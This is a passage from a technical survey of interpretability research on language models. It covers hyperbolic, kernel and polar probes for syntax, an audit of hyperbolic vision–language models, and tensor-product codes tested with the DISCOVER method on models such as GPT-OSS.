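| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 85.1% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
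| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The Poincaré probe scores higher wherever the vectors contain syntax, but no higher on the two uninformative baselines. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe recovers more syntax from BERT without learning to parse. To show how a probe that does parse would score, they put a small recurrent network in front of it so that it could combine information from different words. Its UUAS on ELMo's context-free vectors rose to 74.1%.

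The Poincaré probe's gains were largest on long sentences, and it was also better at recovering the kinds of edges that span many words. The structural probe does badly on these edges, so some of its misses evidently come from the probe and not from BERT. The Poincaré probe's lead was larger with very few dimensions, as one would expect from the WordNet results.

Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature. The score was best near −1, the curvature of the standard Poincaré ball, and approached the structural probe's score as the curvature went to zero. The matrices cannot cancel a change in curvature by rescaling the points, because the training target fixes the scale by requiring neighbours in the tree to be at distance 1. The test is therefore good evidence that the curved measure itself helps with tree distance.

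### Does the gain make BERT's syntax hyperbolic?

Chen and colleagues say they cannot conclude this, although they think BERT's syntax may be closer to a Poincaré ball than to flat space. Sarkar's theorem gives little support to even this weaker claim, because it is about plain hyperbolic distance and the probe fits the squared distance. Sarkar's construction makes the geometry tree-like by making the edges long, 14.2 in the example above. The probe instead keeps them at length 1, and two words 16 edges apart in the tree should be only 4 apart in the ball.

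Every tree has a Pythagorean embedding, so flat space can match tree distances exactly once its own distances are squared, and hyperbolic space can't fit them more accurately. For example, a star with edges of length 1 fits exactly in both geometries, with its edges meeting at 90° in flat space and at about 82° in the Poincaré ball. De Sa and colleagues also recommend squaring hyperbolic distance, but because the gradient of plain distance behaves badly when two points nearly coincide.

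The depth scores show how much can change without any change of geometry. Chen and colleagues predict a word's depth from its squared hyperbolic distance to the origin. A point at ordinary distance r from the origin is at hyperbolic distance 2 artanh r, and the exponential map has set r to tanh |QPh|. The two functions cancel, and the predicted depth is

(2 |QPh|)² = 4 |QPh|²

This is Hewitt and Manning's depth probe with B = 2QP, at any curvature. Yet the share of correctly identified roots rose from 88.0% to 91.3% for BERT-base and from 90.1% to 91.7% for layer 16 of BERT-large. Since the two probes compute the same function, these gains must come from training, perhaps from the redundant matrix or a different number of dimensions. The comparison uses the structural probe scores that Hewitt and Manning had published, so training differences could also explain part of the gain in UUAS, though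 the curvature test makes it unlikely that they explain all of it.

The curved measure also gives the probe information that the structural probe lacks, because the same difference between two hidden states produces a larger predicted distance when the words are far from the centre. If two words' vectors differ by 0.5 after the matrices, the predicted tree distance is 1 when one of the vectors is at the centre, but nearly 3 when that vector has length 1 and the difference is at right angles to it. The probe can therefore use information in each word's own position, such as whether the word is likely to be a verb. That could help it predict tree distance even if nothing in BERT is curved.

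Researchers can also look for tree-like distances without training a probe, using a test from Mikhail Gromov. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split the test adds the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest of the three sums are equal, so half the difference between them measures the departure from a tree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the test to the full hidden states of ten open models in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They found that the middle layers were the least tree-like and that the last layers were usually more tree-like.

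The reported figures are divided by the largest distance among the points, so they cannot exceed 0.5, yet those for the middle layers are close to 1. A missing factor of two would explain this and would not affect the comparison between layers. But the test is weak evidence about syntax. Equidistant points get a perfect score, because they could be the leaves of a star, and vectors in many dimensions are often nearly equidistant. Structural probes also recover syntax trees from BERT best near its middle layers, which look least tree-like on this test, so the test does not seem to detect the syntax tree in full hidden states.

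### Kernels

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) asked a broader question in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*: does any non-linear measure of distance work better? They used kernels, functions that stand in for the inner product in a larger space. A kernel κ gives two vectors x and y the squared distance

κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

The ordinary inner product of Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ gives back the structural probe's distance. The polynomial kernel raises this inner product, plus a constant, to a power, and the sigmoid kernel applies the function tanh to a scaled and shifted version of it. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

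κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) = exp(−|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. All of them use the same matrix B, so the number of adjustable parameters stays the same. White and colleagues tested them on the last layer of a multilingual BERT and got these UUAS scores:

| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4% | 50.1% | 43.1% | 61.0% |
| English | 58.0% | 59.7% | 41.6% | 62.8% |
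| Finnish | 59.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 63.1% |
| Korean | 68.6% | 67.6% | 44.5% | 71.9% |
| Tamil | 48.5% | 54.4% | 44.3% | 57.0% |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 55.3% | 51.8% | 61.7% |

Only the RBF kernel helped in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and they connect this to attention. Attention weights are exponentials of a product of two transformed hidden states, and the RBF kernel would have the same form, up to a constant factor, if the vectors Bh all had length 1. BERT might therefore store syntax in a form that its attention can use. However, the resemblance also requires attention to transform both words with the same matrix, and BERT uses two different ones.

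The formula itself undermines the conclusion. The squared RBF distance is

2 − 2 exp(−|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² / 2σ²)

which increases whenever |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)| increases. For any given B, the RBF probe and the linear probe therefore rank all pairs of words in the same order and draw the same minimum spanning tree. A linear probe that took over the matrix from the RBF probe would also score 62.8% in English. The linear map was able to find those trees all along, and training with the linear distance failed to find the right map.

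A likely reason, which White and colleagues point out themselves, is that the RBF distance has an upper limit, here √2. It can therefore never match the tree distance between words two or more edges apart, and its gradient fades for distant pairs. Training then concentrates on telling neighbours from other words, and UUAS depends on that distinction. As with a parser's objective, the edges can improve without the order of the longer distances improving too, and the distance correlation fell in English, Finnish and Korean. The baseline may also have been weak, because White and colleagues write the linear probe's distance without squaring it, and the squared distance had scored better for Hewitt and Manning.

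This argument does not apply to the Poincaré probe, whose distance does not depend on |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)| alone. The probe also improved both the UUAS and the distance correlation, so shifting weight from distant pairs to neighbours cannot explain its gain.

In a follow-up, *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) report that they could not reproduce the kernel probes, and they designed new ones that transform each word's vector before taking the ordinary distance. On the last layer of BERT, their RBF probe scored 69.7% and the linear probe 66.7%. On BERT-large the gap was only 0.7 points. But their published RBF formula, exp(−|Bh|²/2σ²), turns each word into a single number. That would put all the words on a line, where a minimum spanning tree is always a chain. The code may well have computed something else, so it is hard to say how to interpret the three-point gain.

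### Models built with hyperbolic layers

Some researchers build a geometry into the model instead of using a probe to impose one after training. In *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues (2025) trained language models with on the order of a billion parameters that operate entirely in hyperbolic space. Each word attends most to the words closest to it in squared hyperbolic distance, and one version has sub-networks with different curvatures. They report gains of up to 4% over comparable Euclidean designs on exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC. These gains could come from the curvature or from some other effect of the redesign.

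In the July 2026 audit *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang examine whether three families of hyperbolic vision–language models, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, use the curvature they were designed around. These models place images and captions in one space, where general concepts are supposed to lie near the origin and specific ones further out.

Hyperbolic distance is symmetric, so it cannot encode that an owl is a kind of bird but not the reverse. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) addresses this by giving each concept a cone that opens away from the origin. Everything that falls under the concept should lie inside its cone. The training objective of models in the audited families penalises points outside the cones they belong in.

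The audit rests on the fact that hyperbolic space looks flat close up. *Weighted Embeddings for Low-Dimensional Graph Representation* (2024) describes the same effect near the origin, where hyperbolic embeddings behave like Euclidean ones. Curvature therefore matters only if the points are spread out enough to be affected by it. Kim and colleagues measure this with

u = √c · ρ

where −c is the curvature and ρ is the length of a point's coordinate vector. (They use coordinates that are not confined to a ball.) The geometry stretches distances around a point by a factor of u/arsinh(u) compared with flat space. The stretch is 13.5% at u = 1. In the seven released models, u was at most 0.37 and the stretch at most 2.2%, so in practice they are almost flat.

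The designers had set a minimum of 0.1 for c, and training tended to push c down to that limit. Kim and colleagues retrained models with the minimum lowered to 0.001. In the base-size HyCoCLIP, c fell to about 0.009 while the vectors became about three times as long, which left u at 0.20. Retrieval and classification scores changed only modestly, with some rising and others falling.

The cones partly explain why the curvature falls. The angle between a cone's axis and its side is arcsin(2K/u), where K is a constant, and it reaches its maximum of 90° when u drops to 2K. Lowering the curvature reduces u, which widens the cones so that they exclude fewer points. The penalty then shrinks even though the model has learned nothing about which concept is more general. In the audited models, the cones around captions, which training uses, were fully or almost fully open, so the low rate of violations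 is weak evidence of a learned hierarchy. When Kim and colleagues removed the cone penalty, the curvature still fell, but more slowly, so the penalty is not the only cause.

They also checked whether specific concepts lie further out than general ones, using 100 pairs of an image class and its broader category. No released model did detectably better on the true pairs than on randomly matched ones. The check could reliably detect only differences of about 13.5 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a weaker effect. Some traces of order appeared elsewhere. For example, captions of whole images tended to have longer vectors than captions of regions within them.

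In the base-size models, the angles between class vectors still correlated with WordNet distances at 0.46 to 0.49, compared with 0.37 for CLIP, the Euclidean model they build on. Adding the vectors' lengths barely improved the prediction. These models seem to encode the taxonomy in the directions of their vectors, which doesn't require curved space.

The same calculation puts the Poincaré probe, unlike the vision–language models, in a strongly curved region. Its training target requires two words eight edges apart in the tree to be √8 ≈ 2.8 apart in the ball, so at least one of them lies 1.4 or more from the centre, where the stretch is about 37%. The vision–language models' objectives contain no such requirement.

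Kim and colleagues did not examine language models such as HELM, and their results leave open whether other hyperbolic designs use their curvature. But in the models they retrained, benchmark scores stayed about the same when c fell to a tenth of its value. HELM's benchmark gains alone therefore do not show that its curvature is responsible. Measuring u in HELM's layers would at least show whether they operate far enough from the origin for curvature to matter.

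## How the polar probe reads the type and direction of a relation

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape. In both, each noun is one edge from the verb and two edges from the other noun, so even perfect tree distances do not show who is chasing whom. Distance is also symmetric, so it cannot show that "cat" depends on "chases" and not the reverse. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe gives the direction of the edge, but it does not distinguish subjects from objects, because both nouns are at depth 1.

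Subtracting one word's hidden state from another's gives a vector, and the structural probe uses only its length. The vector also has a direction, which reverses if the order of subtraction is swapped. If verb-to-subject differences all pointed one way and verb-to-object differences another, the direction would show both the type of relation and which word is the head.

### Difference vectors that cluster by relation

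Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) found the first signs of this in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. They trained structural probes on 11 languages. A probe trained on ten of the languages recovered on average 70.4% of the edges in the eleventh, compared with 76.8% for a probe trained on that language and 52.9% for a model with untrained layers. Multilingual BERT therefore seems to represent the syntax of different languages in overlapping parts of its space.

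They then computed B(h_head − h_dependent) for every edge with a 32-dimensional probe. They plotted 100,000 of these vectors with t-SNE, which draws data in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The vectors formed clusters that mostly matched the relations of Universal Dependencies (UD), and edges of the same type from different languages shared a cluster. The probe had been trained only on tree distances, without relation labels.

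Some clusters did not match UD's relation types. Adjectives before a noun were separate from adjectives after it, and determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Subjects and objects formed separate clusters, but indirect objects were grouped with direct objects. Some of these groupings evidently depend on word order or the particular words involved.

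Chi and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and did not measure how well they agree with UD. When they replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis (PCA), which shows the directions of greatest variation, no pattern was visible. In the model with untrained layers, the clusters were mostly of single words, such as English "for", and did not combine examples from different languages. The cross-lingual clusters therefore depend on training, but a cluster in a t-SNE plot does not show that a relation has one fixed direction.

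### One matrix for distance and direction

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, tested for fixed directions with the polar probe. Like the structural probe, it is a single matrix B. Each edge has an edge vector s = h_head − h_dependent, and training adds an angular loss, the average over pairs of edges of

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

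where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The target t is 1 if the edges have the same type and 0 if they do not. The loss is lowest when edges of the same type are parallel and edges of different types are perpendicular. The full objective is the structural probe's loss on squared distances plus ten times the angular loss.

After training, adding up the vectors Bs of all edges of one type gives a prototype for that type. Reading a sentence then takes three steps:

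1. Squared distances between the words give a minimum spanning tree, as with the structural probe.
2. For each edge in that tree, the probe compares B(hᵢ − hⱼ) with every prototype. The type is the one whose cosine has the largest absolute value.
3. If that cosine is positive, word i is the head. If it is negative, word j is.

In a two-dimensional toy example, the subject prototype is (1, 0), the object prototype is (0, 1), and B maps "chases" to (0, 0), "cat" to (−0.9, −0.2) and "mouse" to (0.1, −1.1).

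| Difference | Vector | Squared length | Cosine with subject | Cosine with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat − chases | (−0.9, −0.2) | 0.85 | −0.98 | −0.22 |
| chases − mouse | (−0.1, 1.1) | 1.22 | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| cat − mouse | (−1.0, 0.9) | 1.81 | – | – |

The spanning tree uses the two shorter connections. The first is a subject edge, and its negative cosine means that the second word, "chases", is the head. The second is an object edge, and its positive cosine means that the first word, also "chases", is the head. In the reversed sentence, "cat" and "mouse" would ideally trade places. The squared lengths would stay the same, and only the directions would show that the mouse is now the subject.

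Written from dependent to head, this sentence's two edges are (0.9, 0.2) and (−0.1, 1.1). Their cosine is 0.13 and the target is 0, so the pair adds about 0.02 to the angular loss. A subject edge of (0.8, −0.3) from another sentence would have a cosine of 0.84 with the first edge. The target for that pair is 1, so it would add about 0.03.

At most two relation types can have mutually perpendicular directions in a plane. UD has several dozen types, so a perfect score on the angular loss requires at least that many dimensions.

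### What the scores measure

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of blogs, emails, reviews and other web text annotated with UD trees, and tested it on 1,869 others. They probed BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral. For relation types, they report the AUC, which is the probability that a random pair of edges of the same type has a higher cosine than a random pair of edges of different types. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

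| Edge vectors from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Raw hidden states, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50% |

The raw hidden states do well because words of the same class lie close together. A determiner edge connects a determiner to a word that is usually a noun, while a subject edge usually connects a noun to a verb. Subtracting the vector of a word in one class from that of a word in another gives a similar result each time, regardless of what the model encodes about the sentence. This explains how to tell determiners from subjects, but not subjects from objects, which are both usually nouns attached to verbs.

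The structural probe probably does worse than no probe at all because its objective rewards making all the edges of a sentence perpendicular, even two of the same type. The comparison also favours the polar probe, the only one of the three trained on relation labels. The untrained model's 50% is surprisingly low, because even an untrained network preserves information about which word it received, and a few words such as "the" account for many of the determiner edges.

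The labelled attachment score is stricter because it counts a word only if the probe finds both its head and the type of the edge. All three models scored best at layer 16, with 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 and 60.6% for Mistral. The UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's, so adding directions made little difference to how well the probe found edges. The best number of dimensions for Llama 2 was 128.

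These scores do not establish that the type of a relation lies in the difference between two words. In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) had already extracted labelled, directed trees with a linear probe called DepProbe. As Arps and colleagues explain, DepProbe uses one matrix for distances and another that labels each word with the relation to its head, using only that word's hidden state. The root of a tree determines the direction of every edge. Diego-Simón and colleagues say that the polar probe matches DepProbe's performance. The hidden state of "cat" alone may therefore encode that the word is a subject, and subtraction would pass this information to the edge vector.

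### Nested sentences

If a relation always has the same direction, adding a clause elsewhere in the sentence should not move the words of the main clause. Diego-Simón and colleagues checked this with a benchmark of 100 nested sentences and two shorter versions of them:

- The book fascinates my teacher.
- The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher.
- The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher.

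In a PCA plot of the probe's points, the words of the main clause were arranged almost the same way at all three levels. The probe also identified most relation types inside the added clauses, with some errors.

Part of this stability is automatic in models that process text from left to right. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the hidden states for "the book" cannot depend on the added clause, because the clause comes later. Stability is informative for the words "fascinates my teacher", which come after up to seven additional words. The added clause itself is harder for the probe, because a noun next to a verb, like "car" before "reads", can cause errors, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found in later tests.

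### Two dependents with the same relation

In "the big red dog", both adjectives modify "dog", and UD gives both edges the same type. If every edge of that type had exactly the same vector, "big" and "red" would be at the same point. The probe would then predict a distance of 0 between them, but their tree distance is 2.

The problem also affects words that do not share a head. Suppose every type has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. For each type, the path between two words has a net count, which is the number of edges travelled towards the root minus the number travelled away from it. The predicted distance is the sum of the squares of these net counts. In "The cat chases the mouse", the path between the articles goes up a determiner edge and a subject edge, then down an object edge and a determiner edge. The determiner edges cancel, so the prediction is 1 + 1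 = 2 instead of 4. Two edges of the same type in a row, travelled in the same direction, make the prediction too large, giving 2² = 4 instead of 2. The prediction is certain to be right only if no type occurs twice on the path.

The two parts of the polar probe's objective conflict on sentences that repeat a relation. Coenen and colleagues showed that an exact Pythagorean embedding makes all the edges of a sentence perpendicular, but the angular loss rewards making some of them parallel, so no matrix can satisfy both parts perfectly.

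Researchers had met the same problem in knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Michael Jackson published the song Thriller". One early method, TransE, gives each relation a fixed vector r and places entities so that h + r = t, where h might be the singer and t the song. In *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that all songs by one singer then get the same vector. Before comparing entities, they remove one direction from the entities' vectors, a different one for each relation, so songs can differ in that direction. In *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2015) require only that t point in the same direction as h + r, so songs by one singer can lie at different distances from the origin.

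Length is less helpful for the polar probe. The angular loss does not depend on length, so "big" could lie 0.8 from "dog" and "red" 1.2 from it in the same direction. The adjectives would then be distinct points, but only 0.4 apart, and the spanning tree would attach "red" to "big". The same error occurs with any two different lengths, because the farther adjective is always closer to the nearer one than to the noun. The unequal edge lengths that Coenen and colleagues found in BERT-large do not help, because they vary between relations, and separating the two adjectives requires different lengths within one relation.

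It works better to separate edges of the same type in other dimensions. Suppose each edge is the sum of a part shared by its type and a private part, with the private parts perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. If the edges have length 1 and the cosine between two edges of the same type is c, the squared distance between "big" and "red" is 2 − 2c. This must be more than 1 for the spanning tree to be correct, so c must be below 0.5. The cosine of each edge with the shared direction is √c. At c = 0.25, the squared distance between the adjectives is 1.5, and each edge has a cosine of 0.5 with its own prototype and about 0 with the others. The probe can then read both the tree and the types correctly, though neither loss is zero. The private part doesn't have to be related to syntax and could be noise or leftover differences in meaning between "big" and "red".

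The published scores are consistent with this. If dependents with the same relation regularly coincided, the spanning tree would lose correct edges, yet the polar probe's UUAS is as good as the structural probe's. An AUC of 95% means that pairs of edges of the same type usually have higher cosines than pairs of different types, but those cosines need not be near 1. A direct test would measure the angle between edges like those of "big" and "red", which averages over all edges do not show. Even if the two points coincided, the model could still tell the adjectives apart, because the probe discards most dimensions of the hidden states.

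### From syntax to family trees and metro maps

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applied the method to relations that a text describes. They gave the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 short descriptions of made-up situations, such as "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." Each description ended with a list of the objects in a fixed order. The probe used the hidden states from that list so that objects would not appear related just because the description mentioned them together.

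Diego-Simón and colleagues generated three of the five kinds of situation from regular grids: the order of variables by size, objects in a plane, and people who follow or help one another. In these grids, each relation is a step in a fixed direction and no object has two immediate neighbours on the same side, so the design avoids collisions.

The other two kinds, family trees and metro maps, do not fit a flat space with fixed directions. Sisters are siblings of each other, so a sibling vector would have to equal its own reverse. Only the zero vector does, and it would put all the sisters at one point. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore gave "sibling of" no direction. Adding a mother vector and a father vector also leads to the same point in either order, but a mother's father and a father's mother are different people. On a metro map, two stops can be close together on paper but far apart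 by train.

In the middle layers, predicted and true distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80, and the correlation for relation types was about 0.50 to 0.70. Both were near zero in an untrained model. Metro maps had lower type scores than the other domains, as expected from the geometry. Type scores for family trees were relatively high even in early layers, probably because first names indicate gender. The method worked much worse on larger structures. For metro maps and for people who follow or help one another, adding two entities cut the type score by more than half. Unfamiliar entity names reduced performance more than unfamiliar wording for the relations.

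Diego-Simón and colleagues also compared the probe's errors with the model's answers to questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" When the probe got the relation types wrong, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. The probe's errors in distance did not correlate with that score. Adding a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct entity made the correct answer more likely, and subtracting it made that answer less likely. The effect was clearest in the middle layers.

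## Tensor products that store a whole structure in one vector

The structural and polar probes find a tree by comparing the vectors of different words, but sometimes a network has only one vector to work with. For example, the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues had to fit a whole sequence into a single hidden state. Similarly, the vector a language model computes at the full stop of a sentence can draw on every word before it.

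A vector that stores a whole sentence structure has to record which words occurred and where each one belongs. Adding up word vectors loses each word's place. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem", usually about the brain, for the question of how a network can tie each element to its place. Smolensky (1987) proposed a general answer, the tensor product representation, and developed it further in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

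### Multiplying each word by its position

The method treats a structure as a set of pairs, each made up of a filler, such as the word "cats", and a role, such as subject. Every filler and every role has its own vector. The outer product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table of numbers with fᵢrⱼ in row i and column j. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the tables for all its pairs.

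Suppose that "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (0.6, 0.8) and the object role is (0.8, −0.6). With cats as the subject and dogs as the object, the tables are:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 0.8, −0.6 | 2.4, −1.8 |
| Sum | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.0, −1.0 |

The inner product of each row of the sum with the subject role recovers the subject, an operation called unbinding. The top row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, and the bottom row gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Unbinding with the object role gives (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". If the two animals trade places, the sum has the rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2.6, 1.8), so the two sentences no longer share a code.

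Unbinding is this simple because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If the roles are only linearly independent, unbinding is still exact, but each role needs a separate unbinding vector. That vector's inner product is 1 with its own role and 0 with all the others. For the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1), the unbinding vectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as roles. With fewer dimensions, reading the filler of one role also picks up traces of the fillers in other roles. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation because the code gets worse gradually as the structure grows.

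### Trees and the growth in size

In a binary tree, a position is a path of left and right turns from the root, so two role vectors, L and R, are enough to build a role for every position. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" is the left child of the root, and the phrase "chase dogs" is the right child. The code is

cats ⊗ L + chase ⊗ L ⊗ R + dogs ⊗ R ⊗ R

where the last factor of each term is the first turn from the root. Unbinding R from the last factor removes "cats" and leaves chase ⊗ L + dogs ⊗ R, which is the code that "chase dogs" would have on its own. A phrase has no token, but in this code it is a part that a linear operation can extract. *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (2011) defines such operations for left and right subtrees, and adds a third role for the label of the phrase itself.

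The drawback is size. If fillers have 10 dimensions and roles have 2, a filler at the root takes up 10 numbers, and each further level takes up twice as many as the one above it. The levels have different sizes, so they have to be stored side by side. For levels 0 to 5, that makes

10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 = 630

numbers, and at depth 10 the total is 20,470. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) instead gives each complete path its own role vector, perpendicular to the others. This saves nothing for a full tree, because levels 0 to 5 have 63 positions, and 63 perpendicular roles with 10-dimensional fillers again take 630 numbers. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) avoids the problem by storing only the positions that a tree actually uses. A hidden state cannot do this, because it has the same number of dimensions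 for every sentence.

### Compressed codes

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, keep the code the same length as a single filler. Fillers and roles each have n numbers, so their outer product has n². Plate's method adds the entries along each diagonal of this n-by-n table, wrapping around at the edges, which leaves n sums. For n = 3, the first sum is f₁r₁ + f₂r₃ + f₃r₂. The result can serve as a filler in a larger structure, so nesting does not lengthen the code.

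Compressing n² numbers into n sums loses information, so unbinding returns only a noisy copy of the filler, mixed with remnants of everything else in the code. A second step compares this copy with all known fillers and picks the closest.

The matrix method of Wattenberg and Viégas, which uses one matrix per step on a word's path, involves the same tradeoff. *Banach-Tarski Embeddings and Transformers* (2023) defines it for trees in general. For example, if the matrices are random rotations of a 768-dimensional space and a sentence has 25 words with random vectors of length 1, undoing the rotations for one position returns the right word plus rotated copies of the other 24. The right word has an inner product of about 1 with the result, while a wrong word scores around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.18. This is enough to identify the right word from a short list of candidates. Among 30,000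 words, however, the best wrong score would typically be about 0.7, and the method would misidentify some words.

Researchers call the compressed codes vector symbolic architectures. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) describes both these codes and tensor products as having one operation for binding and another for unbinding.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky and Plate devised these codes as ways to build structure into a network. In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported on whether ordinary networks arrive at something similar through training. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a hidden state h with the formula

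h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where the sum runs over the role–filler pairs in the input. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant vector b to make the squared error as small as possible, and leaves the network unchanged. W allows the tensor product to have a different size from the hidden state. It also lets the formula cover the compressed codes, since adding up diagonals is a linear operation.

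DISCOVER builds a hidden state from the words and their roles, whereas a probe reads from an existing one. McCoy and colleagues replaced the network's real hidden state with this constructed one, ran the rest of the network, and counted how often the entire output was correct.

The researcher has to decide in advance what the roles are. For the letter M in the list Q M Z C, the options included:

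| Role scheme | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left to right | second |
| Right to left | third from last |
| Bidirectional | second and third from last |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | the same as for every other letter |

The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of the three tasks and four designs, including recurrent networks and transformers. In all twelve combinations, the approximations with bidirectional roles gave the correct output at least 97% of the time on average.

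The formula is restrictive enough that it can fail to fit a network's vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z minus the one for Q S plus the one for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. These roles gave a poor approximation of the recurrent networks that reversed lists, whereas right-to-left roles did nearly as well as bidirectional ones. The neighbour scheme, with 729 roles, did worse than the bidirectional scheme, with 21, so extra parameters do not guarantee a good fit. Bag-of-words roles failed on all three tasks but worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

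### The full stops of seven language models

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. They used the vector at the full stop, the first point at which these models have seen the whole sentence. To check that this vector contains the sentence, they trained a small transformer to write out the preceding text from the vector alone. It reproduced simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It usually got more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns completely right, and more than 50% of complex sentences with several clauses or passive verbs.

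They then gave this decoder DISCOVER's approximations. For the simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object were enough for a perfect score. For the lists, approximations that used bidirectional positions as roles did about as well as the real vectors.

For complex sentences, bidirectional word positions approximated the full stop's vector substantially better than syntactic roles did in all seven models. A word's syntactic role was the chain of relation labels from that word to the root of the dependency tree, for example "adjective of the subject of the main verb". If the vector stored a tree, these roles should have given the better approximation.

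McCoy and colleagues also trained new decoders to write out the constituency tree or the dependency tree instead of the words in order, and word positions still gave the best fit. The earlier result therefore doesn't seem to arise just because writing words in order requires little syntax. The full stop's vector seems to be mainly an ordered list of words, which a decoder can learn to parse.

The decoder also did better on DISCOVER's approximations than on the real vectors it had been trained on. For complex sentences in GPT-OSS's middle layer, it scored 96% on the approximations and 71% on the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors follow the formula imperfectly and that DISCOVER supplies a clean version. Some improvement would be expected anyway, because DISCOVER computes its vector from the sentence itself, so a word that is only weakly encoded in the real vector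 is encoded at full strength in the approximation.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

Since the decoders were separate networks, these results do not show that a language model uses the structure itself. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it did six kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
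| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. |
| Running code | Reverse the list S, M, V | V, M, S |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Past to present | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| Statement to question | The spy will help the poet. | Will the spy help the poet? |

The actual inputs were longer. The code task, for instance, defined two functions and two lists, then applied one of the functions to one of the lists. At each of the 25 layers, DISCOVER replaced the vector of every token that could differ between examples, so GPT-OSS had to answer from the formula alone.

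The best role scheme assumes that each token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones. Each role combines an earlier word's position in the task with the current token's position. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector of "helped" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at the verb". With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse. Schemes that used plain word positions as roles also did worse, but only slightly on the three language tasks.

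The arithmetic result is surprising because the formula adds up one term per token. No term depends on two numbers at once, so none represents the product of −6 and 3. GPT-OSS can evidently still work out the answer from vectors that store the numbers separately.

### What a good fit leaves open

A successful replacement shows that the formula contains the information the rest of the network needs, but the network's own vectors may contain less. If a network recorded only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because DISCOVER could leave the right-to-left half of each role unused. McCoy and colleagues wrote the rules that assign each token a position in the task, and they used the same roles at every layer. The good fit on the code task therefore does not prove that GPT-OSS has a separate role for a position such as the second letter of the list named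 x.

The fit also doesn't show whether the encoding is a tensor product, Plate's code or another member of the family, since the formula covers them all. It doesn't show how a transformer produces such vectors either. Most networks have no component that computes an outer product of fillers and roles.

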